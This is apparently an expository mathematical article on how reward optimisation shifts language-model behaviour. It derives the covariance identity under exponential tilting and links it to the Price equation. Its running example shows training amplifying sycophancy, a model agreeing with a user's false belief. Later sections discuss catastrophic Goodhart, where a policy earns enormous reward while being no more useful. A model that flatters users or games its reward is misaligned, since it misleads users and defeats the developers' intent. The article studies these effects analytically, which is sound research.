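# Covariance with reward as the first-order change in behaviour under exponential tilting

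## Policies, rewards and exponential tilting

Exponential tilting changes a probability distribution so that outcomes with high scores become more likely. It multiplies the probability of each outcome by the exponential of β times that outcome's score, where β sets the strength of the tilt, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In machine learning, tilting is the standard idealised description of training a language model (a program that generates text) to produce responses that score well. Such training often changes other features of the responses too. A model trained to please human raters may also write longer answers, or agree more often with users who are wrong. As β increases from zero, the average of any measurable feature of the responses initially changes at a rate equal to that feature's covariance with the score.

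### Policies, rewards and features

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each response to a prompt, which is the input text. A language model is a policy. π(y | x) is the probability that policy π gives to response y when the prompt is x. The term "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical signal. In classical reinforcement learning problems, a policy chooses a long series of actions, and each action changes the situation in which the next one happens. The usual setting for language models is much simpler. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the whole response counts as one action, receives a single score, and has no influence on which prompt comes next. Each prompt can therefore be treated as a separate problem, with its own list of responses and their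 probabilities.

The base policy, π₀, is the policy before any optimisation against the reward, though it may already have had other training. For example, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline whose starting policy has already been trained on examples of high-quality responses.

The reward, r(x, y), is a number that scores response y to prompt x. It may come from a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of responses, or from an automatic check such as running code against its tests. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats both cases as one optimisation problem in which only the source of the reward differs. The mathematics below applies to both, provided the reward stays fixed while the policy changes, even if the reward doesn't measure anything worthwhile.

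A behavioural feature, g(x, y), is any number computed from a prompt x and a response y. Examples are the response's length in words and a number equal to 1 if the response agrees with the user and 0 if it does not. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a feature of the second kind to study sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's belief even when the belief is false. The feature only measures the responses and plays no part in the optimisation, in which the reward drives the change in the policy.

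Two ideas from basic probability are also necessary. The expectation of g under a policy π, written E_π[g], is its average: multiply each response's value of g by the response's probability and add up the products. For a yes-or-no feature the expectation is simply the probability that a response has the feature. The covariance of g and r is

Cov(g, r) = E[g·r] − E[g]·E[r].

The covariance of g with reward is positive when responses with above-average g tend to have above-average reward, and negative when they tend to have below-average reward. The reward covariance is this quantity over the responses to one prompt under the base policy. With several prompts, one computes it for each prompt and then averages the results. Pooling all the responses first would give a different number. For example, if easy questions tend to get both short answers and high rewards, the pooled data will show a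 link between brevity and reward even if there is none among the answers to any single question.

### The four-response example

Suppose a user believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and suppose the base policy has only four possible responses.

| Response | What it does | Probability under π₀ | Reward r | Feature g (agrees?) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | agrees warmly | 0.2 | 2 | 1 |
| B | agrees curtly | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
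| C | corrects clearly | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| D | corrects at length | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of agreement is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The average reward is 0.2·2 + 0.5·1 = 0.9, since B and D contribute nothing. Only response A has both g and r above zero, so the average of g·r is 0.2·2 = 0.4, and the reward covariance is 0.4 − 0.3·0.9 = 0.13.

For a yes-or-no feature, another natural comparison is the mean reward gap, which is the average reward of responses with the feature minus the average reward of those without it. Here agreeing responses earn 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 on average and correcting responses earn 0.5/0.7 = 0.71, so the gap is 0.62. Only the warm agreement raises the average for agreeing responses, since a curt agreement scores below a clear correction.

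### The tilted policy

The exponential tilt of the base policy at strength β is

π_β(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(β·r(x, y)) / Z(β), where Z(β) = E_π₀[exp(β·r)].

The number Z(β) is the average of exp(βr) under the base policy, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Each prompt has its own Z(β). The strength β is called the inverse temperature, a term from physics, where the same formula gives the probability of each possible state of a system at a given temperature.

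At β = 0.1 the calculation for the four responses runs as follows.

| Response | π₀ | exp(0.1·r) | Product | π_β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.2214 | 0.2443 | 0.2227 |
| B | 0.1 | 1.0000 | 0.1000 | 0.0912 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.1052 | 0.5526 | 0.5038 |
| D | 0.2 | 1.0000 | 0.2000 | 0.1823 |
| Total | 1.0 | | Z = 1.0969 | 1.0000 |

The probability of agreement is now 0.2227 + 0.0912 = 0.3139, up from 0.300. It rose because, of the two agreeing responses, A gained more probability than B lost. The clear correction C also gained a little.

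Tilting multiplies the ratio of any two responses' probabilities by the exponential of β times the difference in their rewards, so only differences in reward matter. Adding 5 to every reward in the table would not change the tilted probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that adding to the reward any quantity that depends only on the prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Doubling every reward, however, has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β is hard to interpret without the units of the reward.

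At β = 0 every exponential equals 1, so the tilt is the base policy π₀. As β grows without limit, the tilt approaches reward maximisation over the responses that have nonzero probability under π₀, as *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes. A response with probability zero under π₀ keeps probability zero at every β. The paper also allows negative β, which makes low-reward responses more likely, for cases where the reward is badly out of line with what its designers wanted.

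A real language model has too many possible responses to list, so researchers have to approximate the tilted policy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, sampled 8,192 responses for each of 128 prompts and weighted each response by exp(βr), normalizing the weights to sum to 1 for each prompt. Weighted averages over the sample then estimate averages under the tilted policy, without any training of the policy. The method is weak at large β, because responses too rare to appear in the sample could have much of the true tilted probability. This is mostly not a problem at small β, where the weights are nearly equal.

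### Why the tilt is the optimal policy

Exponential tilting is one of many ways to make high-reward responses more likely, and it is the exact solution to the problem that developers commonly set when they train a model against a reward.

Stating that problem requires a measure of how far a policy has moved. The KL divergence of π from π₀ is

KL(π‖π₀) = E_π[log(π/π₀)],

the average, over responses drawn from π, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It is zero when the policies are identical and positive otherwise. The usual training objective is the average reward minus a charge for this distance:

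E_π[r] − KL(π‖π₀)/β.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A learned reward is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, and without some constraint the model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, include a proof that the tilt maximises this objective, and it takes only a few lines of algebra. Taking logarithms in the definition of the tilt gives

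β·r = log Z(β) + log(π_β/π₀).

Now average both sides under an arbitrary policy π and subtract KL(π‖π₀), which is the average of log(π/π₀). The terms in π₀ cancel. What remains on the right is log Z(β) minus the average of log(π/π_β), and that average is itself a KL divergence. Dividing by β gives

E_π[r] − KL(π‖π₀)/β = log Z(β)/β − KL(π‖π_β)/β.

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second subtracts a quantity that is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_β. So the tilt is the only policy that achieves the maximum. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the same result from the same fact, that a KL divergence cannot be negative. He adds the condition that Z(β) be finite, which always holds when there are finitely many responses or when the reward has an upper bound. He also remarks that researchers who fine-tune language models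 largely rediscovered a result that control theorists already had.

In the four-response example with β = 0.1, the objective subtracts 1/β = 10 units of reward for each nat of divergence from the base policy, so only policies close to the base can improve on its score. The base policy has zero divergence and scores 0.900. The tilt has an average reward of 0.9492 and a divergence of 0.00246 nats, for a score of 0.9246. A policy that always answers with A has an average reward of 2, but its divergence is log 5, or 1.61 nats, so its score is about −14.1.

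Real training only approximates the tilt. Aouad and colleagues call tilting an idealised form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Shapira and colleagues similarly say that PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used training algorithm) should come close to the tilt when training runs nearly to convergence and the model is flexible enough to represent the optimal policy. Some recent training recipes drop the KL penalty altogether, including those of GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two Chinese language models released in 2026, according to *Lecture 10* of Lambert's course on post-training. For models like these, the tilt is not the solution of the stated objective, so any use of it needs a separate justification.

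### A warning about β

Papers use β in two opposite ways. Shapira and colleagues, Aouad and colleagues and Dandapanthula and colleagues use it for the inverse temperature, as above. Rafailov and colleagues, Lambert and Dymetman use it for the coefficient of the KL divergence. Their objective is E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π₀), their optimal policy is proportional to π₀·exp(r/β), and a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

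The KL coefficient and the inverse temperature are easy to confuse, and doing so can make a calculation badly wrong. A KL coefficient of 0.1 corresponds to an inverse temperature of 10, which puts the probability of agreement in the four-response example above 0.999. At an inverse temperature of 0.1, the probability is 0.314. An inverse temperature of zero leaves the base policy unchanged, while a KL coefficient of zero removes the KL penalty. From here on, β means the inverse temperature.

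It also measures optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly a procedure favours high reward. Other procedures have their own measures, such as N in best-of-N selection, which draws N responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest reward.

### The question and its answer

To measure how fast the average of g changes as β rises from zero, we divide the change in the average by β and let β shrink toward zero. In the four-response example, average agreement rises by 0.0139 at β = 0.1, a rate of 0.139 per unit of β. The rate is 0.1309 at β = 0.01 and 0.1301 at β = 0.001. These rates approach 0.13, the covariance of agreement and reward under the base policy.

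The agreement between the two numbers is no accident of the example. For any behavioural feature, under mild conditions that come with the proof in the next section,

d/dβ E_π_β[g] at β = 0 equals Cov_π₀(g, r).

Equivalently, for small β, the average of g under the tilt is approximately its average under the base policy plus β times the reward covariance. Shapira and colleagues state the result in this form, with an error that shrinks in proportion to β². In the example at β = 0.1, the approximation gives 0.3 + 0.1·0.13 = 0.313, and the exact value is 0.3139.

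Every term on the right-hand side of the formula is computed under the base policy. We can therefore estimate the initial rate of change before any optimisation by sampling responses from the base model, scoring them and measuring the feature in each.

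## The identity, its proof and its assumptions

The formula for the initial rate is one case of an identity that holds for tilted policies of every strength. Write E_β for an average under the tilted policy π_β and Cov_β for a covariance under it, so that E₀ and Cov₀ refer to the base policy. For a single prompt,

d/dβ E_β[g] = Cov_β(g, r).

At each strength β, the average of g changes with β at a rate equal to the covariance of g and r over the policy's responses at that strength. At β = 0, this rate is the reward covariance, Cov₀(g, r).

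### Proof by the quotient rule

Shapira and colleagues prove the identity with the quotient rule from calculus. The first step is to write an average under the tilt as an average under the base policy. Each response has tilted probability π₀·exp(βr)/Z(β), so

E_β[g] = M(β)/Z(β), where M(β) = E₀[g·exp(βr)] and Z(β) = E₀[exp(βr)].

The quotient rule gives

d/dβ E_β[g] = (M′(β)·Z(β) − M(β)·Z′(β)) / Z(β)²,

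and splitting the fraction gives

d/dβ E_β[g] = M′(β)/Z(β) − (M(β)/Z(β))·(Z′(β)/Z(β)).

Since g and r do not depend on β, the derivative of exp(βr) is r·exp(βr). Moving the derivative inside the average,

M′(β) = E₀[g·r·exp(βr)] and Z′(β) = E₀[r·exp(βr)].

Dividing by Z(β) turns each of these back into an average under the tilt:

M′(β)/Z(β) = E_β[g·r], Z′(β)/Z(β) = E_β[r], M(β)/Z(β) = E_β[g].

Substituting all three,

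d/dβ E_β[g] = E_β[g·r] − E_β[g]·E_β[r] = Cov_β(g, r).

In the four-response example at β = 0, Z is 1, M is 0.3, M′ is 0.4 and Z′ is 0.9, so the rate is 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.13. At β = 0.1 the tilted probabilities give 0.445 − 0.314 × 0.949 = 0.147, so agreement is rising a little faster than at β = 0.

### How probability moves between responses

The identity is easier to picture one response at a time. Taking logarithms in the definition of the tilt gives

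log π_β(y) = log π₀(y) + β·r(y) − log Z(β).

The derivative of log Z(β) is Z′/Z, which is E_β[r]. The logarithm of a response's probability therefore changes at the rate r(y) − E_β[r], and the probability itself changes at the rate

d/dβ π_β(y) = π_β(y)·(r(y) − E_β[r]).

A response's probability rises if its reward is above the current average and falls if its reward is below. At β = 0, where the average reward is 0.9, the rates in the example are as follows.

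| Response | π₀ | r − 0.9 | Initial rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (agrees warmly) | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.22 |
| B (agrees curtly) | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.09 |
| C (corrects clearly) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| D (corrects at length) | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.18 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.00 |

The combined probability of the two agreeing responses changes at a rate of 0.22 − 0.09 = 0.13. The rates for all responses sum to zero because probabilities always add up to 1. *BRAT* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training that reuses the same sampled responses for several updates, builds on the fact that the differences between tilted and base probabilities also sum to zero on every prompt.

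Multiplying each rate by g(y) and summing over y gives the covariance again. *Fast Measurements of Robustness to Changing Priors in Variational Bayes* (2016) includes the general version of this argument. If a distribution depends smoothly on any parameter, the average of g changes at a rate equal to the covariance of g with the derivative of the log-probability. Under exponential tilting, that derivative is the reward minus a constant, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the covariance. If the policy changes in some other way, the derivative may be quite different from the reward, and then the covariance of g with the reward is not the rate at which the average of g changes.

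### A second proof, and a symmetry

The quotient rule treats g and r differently, since r does the tilting and g only measures the result. A second proof treats them alike. Define

K(s, t) = log E₀[exp(s·r + t·g)],

which statisticians call the joint cumulant generating function of r and g. Its derivative with respect to t is

∂K/∂t = E₀[g·exp(sr + tg)] / E₀[exp(sr + tg)].

At s = β and t = 0, the derivative ∂K/∂t equals E_β[g]. Differentiating it with respect to s gives the rate at which E_β[g] changes with β. The initial rate, at β = 0, is therefore the mixed derivative ∂²K/∂s∂t at the origin, which is the coefficient of st in the expansion of K for small s and t.

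The exponential expands as

exp(sr + tg) = 1 + sr + tg + ½(sr + tg)² + …

Averaging under the base policy gives 1 + u, where

u = s·E₀[r] + t·E₀[g] + ½s²·E₀[r²] + st·E₀[g·r] + ½t²·E₀[g²] + …

The logarithm of 1 + u is u − ½u² + … The term u contributes E₀[g·r] to the coefficient of st. Squaring the first two terms of u produces 2st·E₀[r]·E₀[g], so −½u² contributes −E₀[g]·E₀[r]. Hence

∂²K/∂s∂t at the origin = E₀[g·r] − E₀[g]·E₀[r] = Cov₀(g, r).

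The order of differentiation doesn't matter, so we can also differentiate K with respect to s first. At s = 0, ∂K/∂s is the average reward under a policy tilted by g with strength t. Tilting by the feature therefore changes the average reward at the same initial rate as tilting by the reward changes the average feature.

We can check this on the example. Tilting by agreement with strength 0.1 multiplies the probabilities of A and B by 1.105 before rescaling, which raises the average reward from 0.9 to 0.9133, a rate of 0.1325 per unit of strength. Tilting by reward with strength 0.1 raised agreement at a rate of 0.139. The two rates differ at this strength, but both approach 0.13 as the strength goes to zero.

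If a little optimisation for reward makes a model's answers longer, a slight tilt towards long answers would also raise the reward. This can happen even if length does not cause the reward, because long answers from the base policy may contain more detail, and the reward may depend on that detail. Tilting by length favours those detailed answers. Padding every answer with filler would be a different intervention, and the identity does not predict its effect.

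When g is the reward itself, the covariance becomes a variance:

d/dβ E_β[r] = Var_β(r).

A variance is never negative, so the average reward never falls as β rises. In *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, a paper on training control policies with a learned estimate of future reward, Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026) derive the corresponding result for the distance from the base policy, KL(π_β‖π₀) = β·E_β[r] − log Z(β). By the product rule, its derivative with respect to β is E_β[r] + β·Var_β(r) − E_β[r] = β·Var_β(r).

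The KL divergence therefore starts with zero slope, and for small β it is close to ½β²·Var₀(r). In the example, the variance of the reward is 0.49, so the estimate at β = 0.1 is 0.00245 nats, compared with an exact value of 0.00246. Average behaviour changes in proportion to β, while the KL divergence grows in proportion to β², so behaviour can change noticeably even when the KL divergence is very small.

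### Adding a constant to the reward

Adding the same number to every reward for a prompt changes neither the tilt nor the covariance. If c(x) depends only on the prompt x, then for that prompt

Cov₀(g, r + c(x)) = Cov₀(g, r),

because c(x) raises each reward and the average reward by the same amount.

This matters most for rewards learned from people's choices between pairs of responses. As Shapira and colleagues point out, the objective for fitting such a reward depends only on differences between scores, so the data determine the reward only up to an additive constant. Each comparison is between responses to the same prompt, so this constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Two reward models could fit the same comparisons equally well but give very different average scores on a given prompt.

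The invariance holds only when we compute the covariance within each prompt and then average. Suppose half of the prompts have an agreement rate of 0.3 and the other half a rate of 0.5. If we add 10 to every reward on the second half, the tilted policies and the average within-prompt covariance stay the same. But the covariance computed from the pooled responses rises by 0.5, nearly four times the 0.13 in the example. Someone using the pooled figure would wrongly predict a large increase in agreement.

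Doubling every reward doubles the covariance but halves the β needed to reach any given policy, so the product β·Cov₀(g, r) stays the same for that policy.

### What has to stay fixed

The proofs differentiate exp(βr) with each response's reward r held fixed. If developers adjust the reward as the policy changes, r becomes a function of β, written r_β. Giordano, Broderick and Jordan (2017) prove a theorem that covers this case in *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes*. They multiply a base distribution by exp(ρ), where ρ depends smoothly on a parameter, and show that the average of g changes at a rate equal to the covariance of g with the derivative of ρ. Here ρ is β·r_β, so the rate is the covariance of g with r_β + β·(dr_β/dβ).

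The second term is zero at β = 0 if r_β changes smoothly, so adjusting the reward gradually affects later rates but not the initial one. Replacing one reward model with another partway through training is more disruptive, because the relevant covariance is then with the new reward, under the policy that training has already reached.

The identity still holds if the reward contains an error from the outset, as long as we compute the covariance with the reward that actually drives the tilt. Using the reward the developers intended gives the wrong rate. If the two rewards differ by at most ε on every response, the two covariances differ by at most ε times the standard deviation of g, which is 0.458 in the example. With ε = 0.1, if the covariance is 0.13 for one reward, it must lie between 0.084 and 0.176 for the other.

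Dong and colleagues show that if the two rewards differ by at most ε, the probabilities of any event under the two tilted policies differ by at most ½(exp(2βε) − 1). With ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.010 at β = 0.1. At β = 10 it is 3.2, which is uninformative because probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

The feature must also stay fixed as β changes. If g depends on β, the derivative of its average is the covariance plus the average of dg/dβ, by the product rule. For example, a response's length minus the current policy's average length has an average of zero at every β. That average therefore never changes, yet the feature's covariance with reward is the same as that of ordinary length. A win rate against the current model has the same problem, since it stays at one half however much the model changes. Comparisons with a fixed reference, such as the base model, avoid this.

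With many prompts, the rate of change for the whole collection is the average of the within-prompt covariances. Shapira and colleagues conclude that if this average is positive, the feature is more common under the tilt than under the base policy for every β between 0 and some β₀ > 0. The feature may still become less common on individual prompts.

The averaging assumes that the mix of prompts does not change with the policy. In the collection above, with agreement rates of 0.3 and 0.5, overall agreement is 0.40 when the two kinds of prompt are equally common. If the first kind grows to 60% of prompts, overall agreement drops to 0.38 even if the policy stays the same. This 0.02 drop is larger than the 0.0139 change that a tilt of β = 0.1 produced in the example. Such shifts are likely in long conversations, because each new prompt includes the model's earlier replies and the user's reactions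 to them. The identity holds for a fixed set of conversation histories, but a changed model will produce different histories.

Finally, the tilt cannot introduce responses that the base policy never gives. Suppose a fifth response, lavish flattery, would earn a reward of 10 but has probability zero, so it contributes nothing to the covariance. Training on another model's answers, for example, can introduce this response and raise agreement regardless of the covariance. Moving a small share η of the total probability to it, taken evenly from the other responses, raises agreement by 0.7η.

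Language models usually give every possible string a nonzero probability, so zeros are uncommon unless the sampling method cuts off unlikely words. A response with probability one in a trillion is possible in principle, but a researcher who draws a few thousand samples will almost certainly not see it. The identity also assumes that the policy can match the tilted distribution exactly, which a network with a limited number of parameters may not be able to do.

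### Moving the derivative inside the average

The first proof replaced the derivative of an average with the average of a derivative. This is valid for a finite list of responses, because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, but it can fail for infinitely many responses. Shapira and colleagues require g to be bounded but state no condition on r, so their proof leaves the reader to justify this step.

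Bounded g and r are enough. Suppose |g| never exceeds G and |r| never exceeds R. Over a small step h, the exponential changes at the rate

(exp((β + h)r) − exp(βr)) / h.

By Taylor's theorem, this differs from r·exp(βr) by at most

½|h|·R²·exp((|β| + |h|)·R).

The same bound holds for every response. Multiplying by g and averaging shows that the rate of change of M(β) over the step differs from E₀[g·r·exp(βr)] by at most G times that bound, which goes to zero as h does. This proves the formula for M′(β), and setting g = 1 proves the one for Z′(β). The identity then holds at every β, including zero and negative values.

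Many rewards used in practice satisfy this condition. A test that code either passes or fails gives a reward of 0 or 1, and Zhou and colleagues assume a reward between 0 and 1 throughout. Most features are bounded too. Even length has a maximum, because developers limit how much a model can write.

For unbounded rewards, a bound that varies from response to response can replace the fixed one. Giordano and colleagues assume that functions with finite integrals bound the tilted weights over the whole range of the parameter. They then apply the dominated convergence theorem, which allows a limit to be taken inside an average under such a bound.

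For exponential tilting with a bounded feature, it is enough that Z(β) is finite for some range of β on both sides of zero. To see why, choose δ > 0 small enough that Z(2δ) and Z(−2δ) are both finite. Any number is smaller than its own exponential, so |r| is at most exp(δ|r|)/δ. Whenever |β| ≤ δ, it follows that

|r|·exp(βr) ≤ (exp(2δr) + exp(−2δr)) / δ,

and the right-hand side has a finite average.

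A normally distributed reward with variance σ² is unbounded but passes this test. Tilting shifts its average by exactly βσ², so the rate of change is σ², as the identity requires. For an exponentially distributed reward with mean 1, Z(β) = 1/(1 − β) when β is below 1 and is infinite otherwise. The average reward under the tilt is also 1/(1 − β), and its rate of change at β = 0 is 1, the variance of the reward under the base distribution. So the identity holds at zero even though no tilted policy exists for β ≥ 1.

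### Rewards with no lower limit

Some rewards, such as the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a correct answer, have an upper bound but no lower bound. This logarithm is never above zero, so exp(βr) is at most 1 whenever β is positive. Z(β) is therefore finite and the tilt exists.

Perlaza, Bisson and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Risk Minimization with Relative Entropy Regularization*, apply the same mathematics to a distribution over statistical models, with a non-negative loss in place of minus the reward. They prove that the tilt exists at every positive strength and that log Z has derivatives of every order inside the range where it is finite. Zero may lie at the edge of that range, because a negative β multiplies the probability of the worst responses by very large factors. Their formulas for the derivatives at zero assume that log Z is differentiable on both sides.

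Optimisation for reward uses only positive β, so a derivative from the right is usually enough. For bounded g, this derivative also requires the average reward under the base policy to be finite. We can add a constant to make the maximum reward zero, then write r = −L with L ≥ 0. As β increases from 0 to h, exp(−βL) falls at an average rate of (1 − exp(−hL))/h, which never exceeds L and approaches L as h shrinks. If L has a finite average under the base policy, the dominated convergence theorem applies, and the derivative from the right at β = 0 is Cov₀(g, r). An error that shrinks in proportion to β² requires a stronger condition, such as finite variance.

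If the average loss is infinite, the tilted policies still exist, but there is no finite initial rate of change. Suppose the loss exceeds x with probability 1/(1 + x), and let g be 1 when the loss is at most 1 and 0 otherwise. Under the base policy, g has average 0.5. Dividing the increase in that average by β gives 1.93 at β = 0.01, 4.13 at β = 0.0001 and 6.43 at β = 0.000001. Each hundredfold reduction in β adds about 2.3, so the ratio grows without limit as β approaches 0, and no linear approximation describes how fast the average rises under slight tilting.

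### Heavy-tailed rewards

Rewards with no upper limit can cause a worse failure. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a reward heavy-tailed if

exp(tx)·P(r > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0.

If the reward is heavy-tailed, the probability of an extreme reward falls more slowly than any exponential. For any x and any β > 0, the average of exp(βr) is at least exp(βx)·P(r > x), because responses with reward above x alone contribute that much. This lower bound grows without limit as x increases, so Z(β) is infinite for every β > 0. The tilted policy requires dividing by Z(β), so it does not exist at any positive strength.

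The covariance can be finite even when Z(β) is infinite. Suppose a prompt has infinitely many possible responses, and response n has reward n and probability 0.924/n⁴, for n = 1, 2, 3, …. Let g be 0 for the first response and 1 for all the others. Then E₀[g] = 0.076, E₀[r] = 1.111 and E₀[g·r] = 0.187, so the reward covariance is 0.102. But Z(β) is the sum of 0.924·exp(βn)/n⁴. At β = 0.1, the terms shrink until n = 40 and then grow without limit. At β = 0.001, they start growing at n = 4,000. The sum is therefore infinite in both cases.

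In this example, 0.102 is still the left derivative of g at β = 0. It gives the rate at which g falls as β drops below zero, where the tilt favours low rewards. There is no right derivative because g is undefined for β > 0.

The optimisation problem that the tilt normally solves also has no finite maximum. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed with a finite average, there are policies with an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the base policy as low as you like. Their construction takes a very high threshold t and raises the total probability of rewards above t to c/t, for some constant c, leaving relative probabilities unchanged on each side of the threshold. The average reward rises by about c or more, since rewards above t occur with probability c/t. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t)·log(1/P(r > t)). For a heavy-tailed reward, that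 logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases.

In the numerical example, the threshold t is one million and c = 10. The probability of a reward above the threshold rises from about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻⁵. Such rewards average about 1.5 million, so the overall average rises by 15. The KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats, which at β = 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.003 units of reward. Larger values of c and t raise the score further, so the penalised objective has no maximum. The average of g changes by less than 0.00001. A policy can therefore score extremely well on the penalised objective while the behaviour that the covariance was supposed to predict barely changes.

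Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models, which choose text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They shift probability between whole responses according to reward, then work out the next-token probabilities that produce the new distribution. They mainly consider a reward equal to true usefulness plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can earn enormous rewards while being no more useful than the base model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and they acknowledge that whether training produces one depends on the training process.

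They also looked for heavy tails in two real reward models. One, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed rewards to 16,000 sequences generated by the language model Llama 7B-chat. Its scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were harder to interpret. A search for sequences with unusually high reward found one scoring 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but its probability under Llama was so small that using it 1% of the time would mean a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama. Heavy tails did not seem to be a problem for these reward models, although the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

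The construction fails if the tails are light. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average reward must then approach its base value as the KL divergence goes to zero. Capping the reward guarantees this convergence but may create a different problem. They give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed. With a capped reward, the agent would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

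### Why finitely many responses are not enough

A language model with a maximum response length has finitely many possible responses to a prompt, so the reward is bounded, Z(β) is finite for every β, and the identity holds without further conditions. Kwa and colleagues note, in discussing their own theorems, that a distribution over a finite set cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. They call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

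The derivative at zero describes a limit, and a finite set of responses may come close to that limit only when β is extremely small. If we keep only the first 1,000 responses in the heavy-tailed example and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, the average of g is still 0.076 and the covariance still 0.102, to three decimal places. Every tilted policy now exists, so we can compare the linear prediction with the exact value.

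| β | Linear prediction for the average of g | Exact value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| 0.01 | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| 0.03 | 0.079 | 0.998 |

The prediction is excellent at β = 0.01 but useless at β = 0.03, because the factor exp(0.03 × 1,000), about 10 trillion, outweighs the rarity of the responses with the highest rewards. Those responses receive almost all of the probability, and g is 1 for every one of them.

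If the first million responses are kept, the prediction is accurate over a much smaller range of β. The covariance is again 0.102, but even at β = 0.0001 the tilted policy puts almost all its probability on responses with rewards near one million. A researcher who drew 10,000 responses from the base policy would probably see no reward above 100 in either case, and so could not tell the two apart.

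## The same identity in evolutionary biology, physics and statistics

Animal breeders and physicists were already using the identity in the 1960s, with herds and magnets in place of language models.

### Selection as reweighting

Robertson, in *A mathematical model of the culling process in dairy cattle* (1966), studied how removing cows from a herd affects the genetics of milk yield. If farmers keep the cows with the highest yields, any inherited trait that tends to accompany high yield also becomes more common. The size of the change depends on a covariance. Karev, in *Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection*, credits Robertson, Li and Price with independently discovering the formula for this change. The best-known version is in Price's *Selection and Covariance* (1970).

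Suppose that type i makes up a share qᵢ of a population, has trait value zᵢ, and leaves wᵢ offspring on average. The number wᵢ is the type's fitness. If w̄ is the average fitness, the type's share of the next generation is qᵢ·wᵢ/w̄. When offspring have the same trait values as their parents, the average trait changes by

Δz̄ = Σ qᵢ·(wᵢ/w̄ − 1)·zᵢ = Cov(w, z)/w̄.

To apply this to a language model, replace types with responses, the trait z with the feature g, and fitness w with exp(βr). Average fitness becomes Z(β), and

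E_β[g] − E₀[g] = Cov₀(g, exp(βr)) / Z(β).

This formula is exact at every β for which the tilt exists. In the four-response example at β = 0.1, the covariance is 0.0152 and Z is 1.0969, and their ratio is the increase of 0.0139 found earlier. For small β, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr and Z is close to 1, so the right-hand side is close to β·Cov₀(g, r).

Reward therefore corresponds to the logarithm of fitness, which biologists call Malthusian fitness and which is the natural measure when a population reproduces continuously. In the model in *Limiting fitness distributions in evolutionary dynamics* (Smerlak and Youssef, 2015), when there is no mutation, each type's share grows at a rate equal to the share times the difference between the type's Malthusian fitness and the average. The probability of a response changes with β in the same way, so β corresponds to time.

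Price also wrote the covariance as the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the regression line of fitness on the trait. He recommended picturing this line when explaining why deer shed their antlers every year or why dolphins play. If the slope is near zero, selection isn't changing the trait, and the explanation is probably wrong. The formula holds even if the relationship between fitness and the trait is far from linear. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, corrects the common belief that the formula assumes a linear relationship.

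Some biologists think the formula is empty. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, quotes critics who call it a mathematical tautology, comparable to a footballer's advice to score one more goal than the other team. Gardner accepts that it is an identity and makes no prediction by itself, but values it as a general definition of selection. He defines a type's fitness as its new share divided by its old share, which nobody can know until the change has happened.

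Likewise, if a policy π′ uses only responses available to the base policy π₀, the average of g under π′ differs from its average under π₀ by exactly Cov₀(g, π′/π₀). This holds for every training method, but calculating the covariance requires the trained policy. Exponential tilting gives the ratio π′/π₀ in advance, as exp(βr)/Z(β), so the covariance with reward can serve as a forecast.

### The transmission term

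Offspring often differ from their parents, and the full Price equation has a second term for this. Let qᵢ′ be the share of the new population descended from type i, and let zᵢ′ be the average trait among those descendants. Then

Δz̄ = Σ (qᵢ′ − qᵢ)·zᵢ + Σ qᵢ′·(zᵢ′ − zᵢ).

The first sum is the selection term, Cov(w, z)/w̄. The second is the transmission term, the average difference between descendants and their ancestors.

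Price illustrated the distinction with students taking a course. Suppose half of them have an IQ of 90 and a 50% chance of finishing, and the other half have an IQ of 110 and a 75% chance. The average IQ is 100 among those who start and 102 among those who finish, so selection contributes 2 points. If the course also lowers each finisher's IQ by 3 points, the transmission term is −3, and the average falls by 1 point even though the covariance between IQ and finishing is positive.

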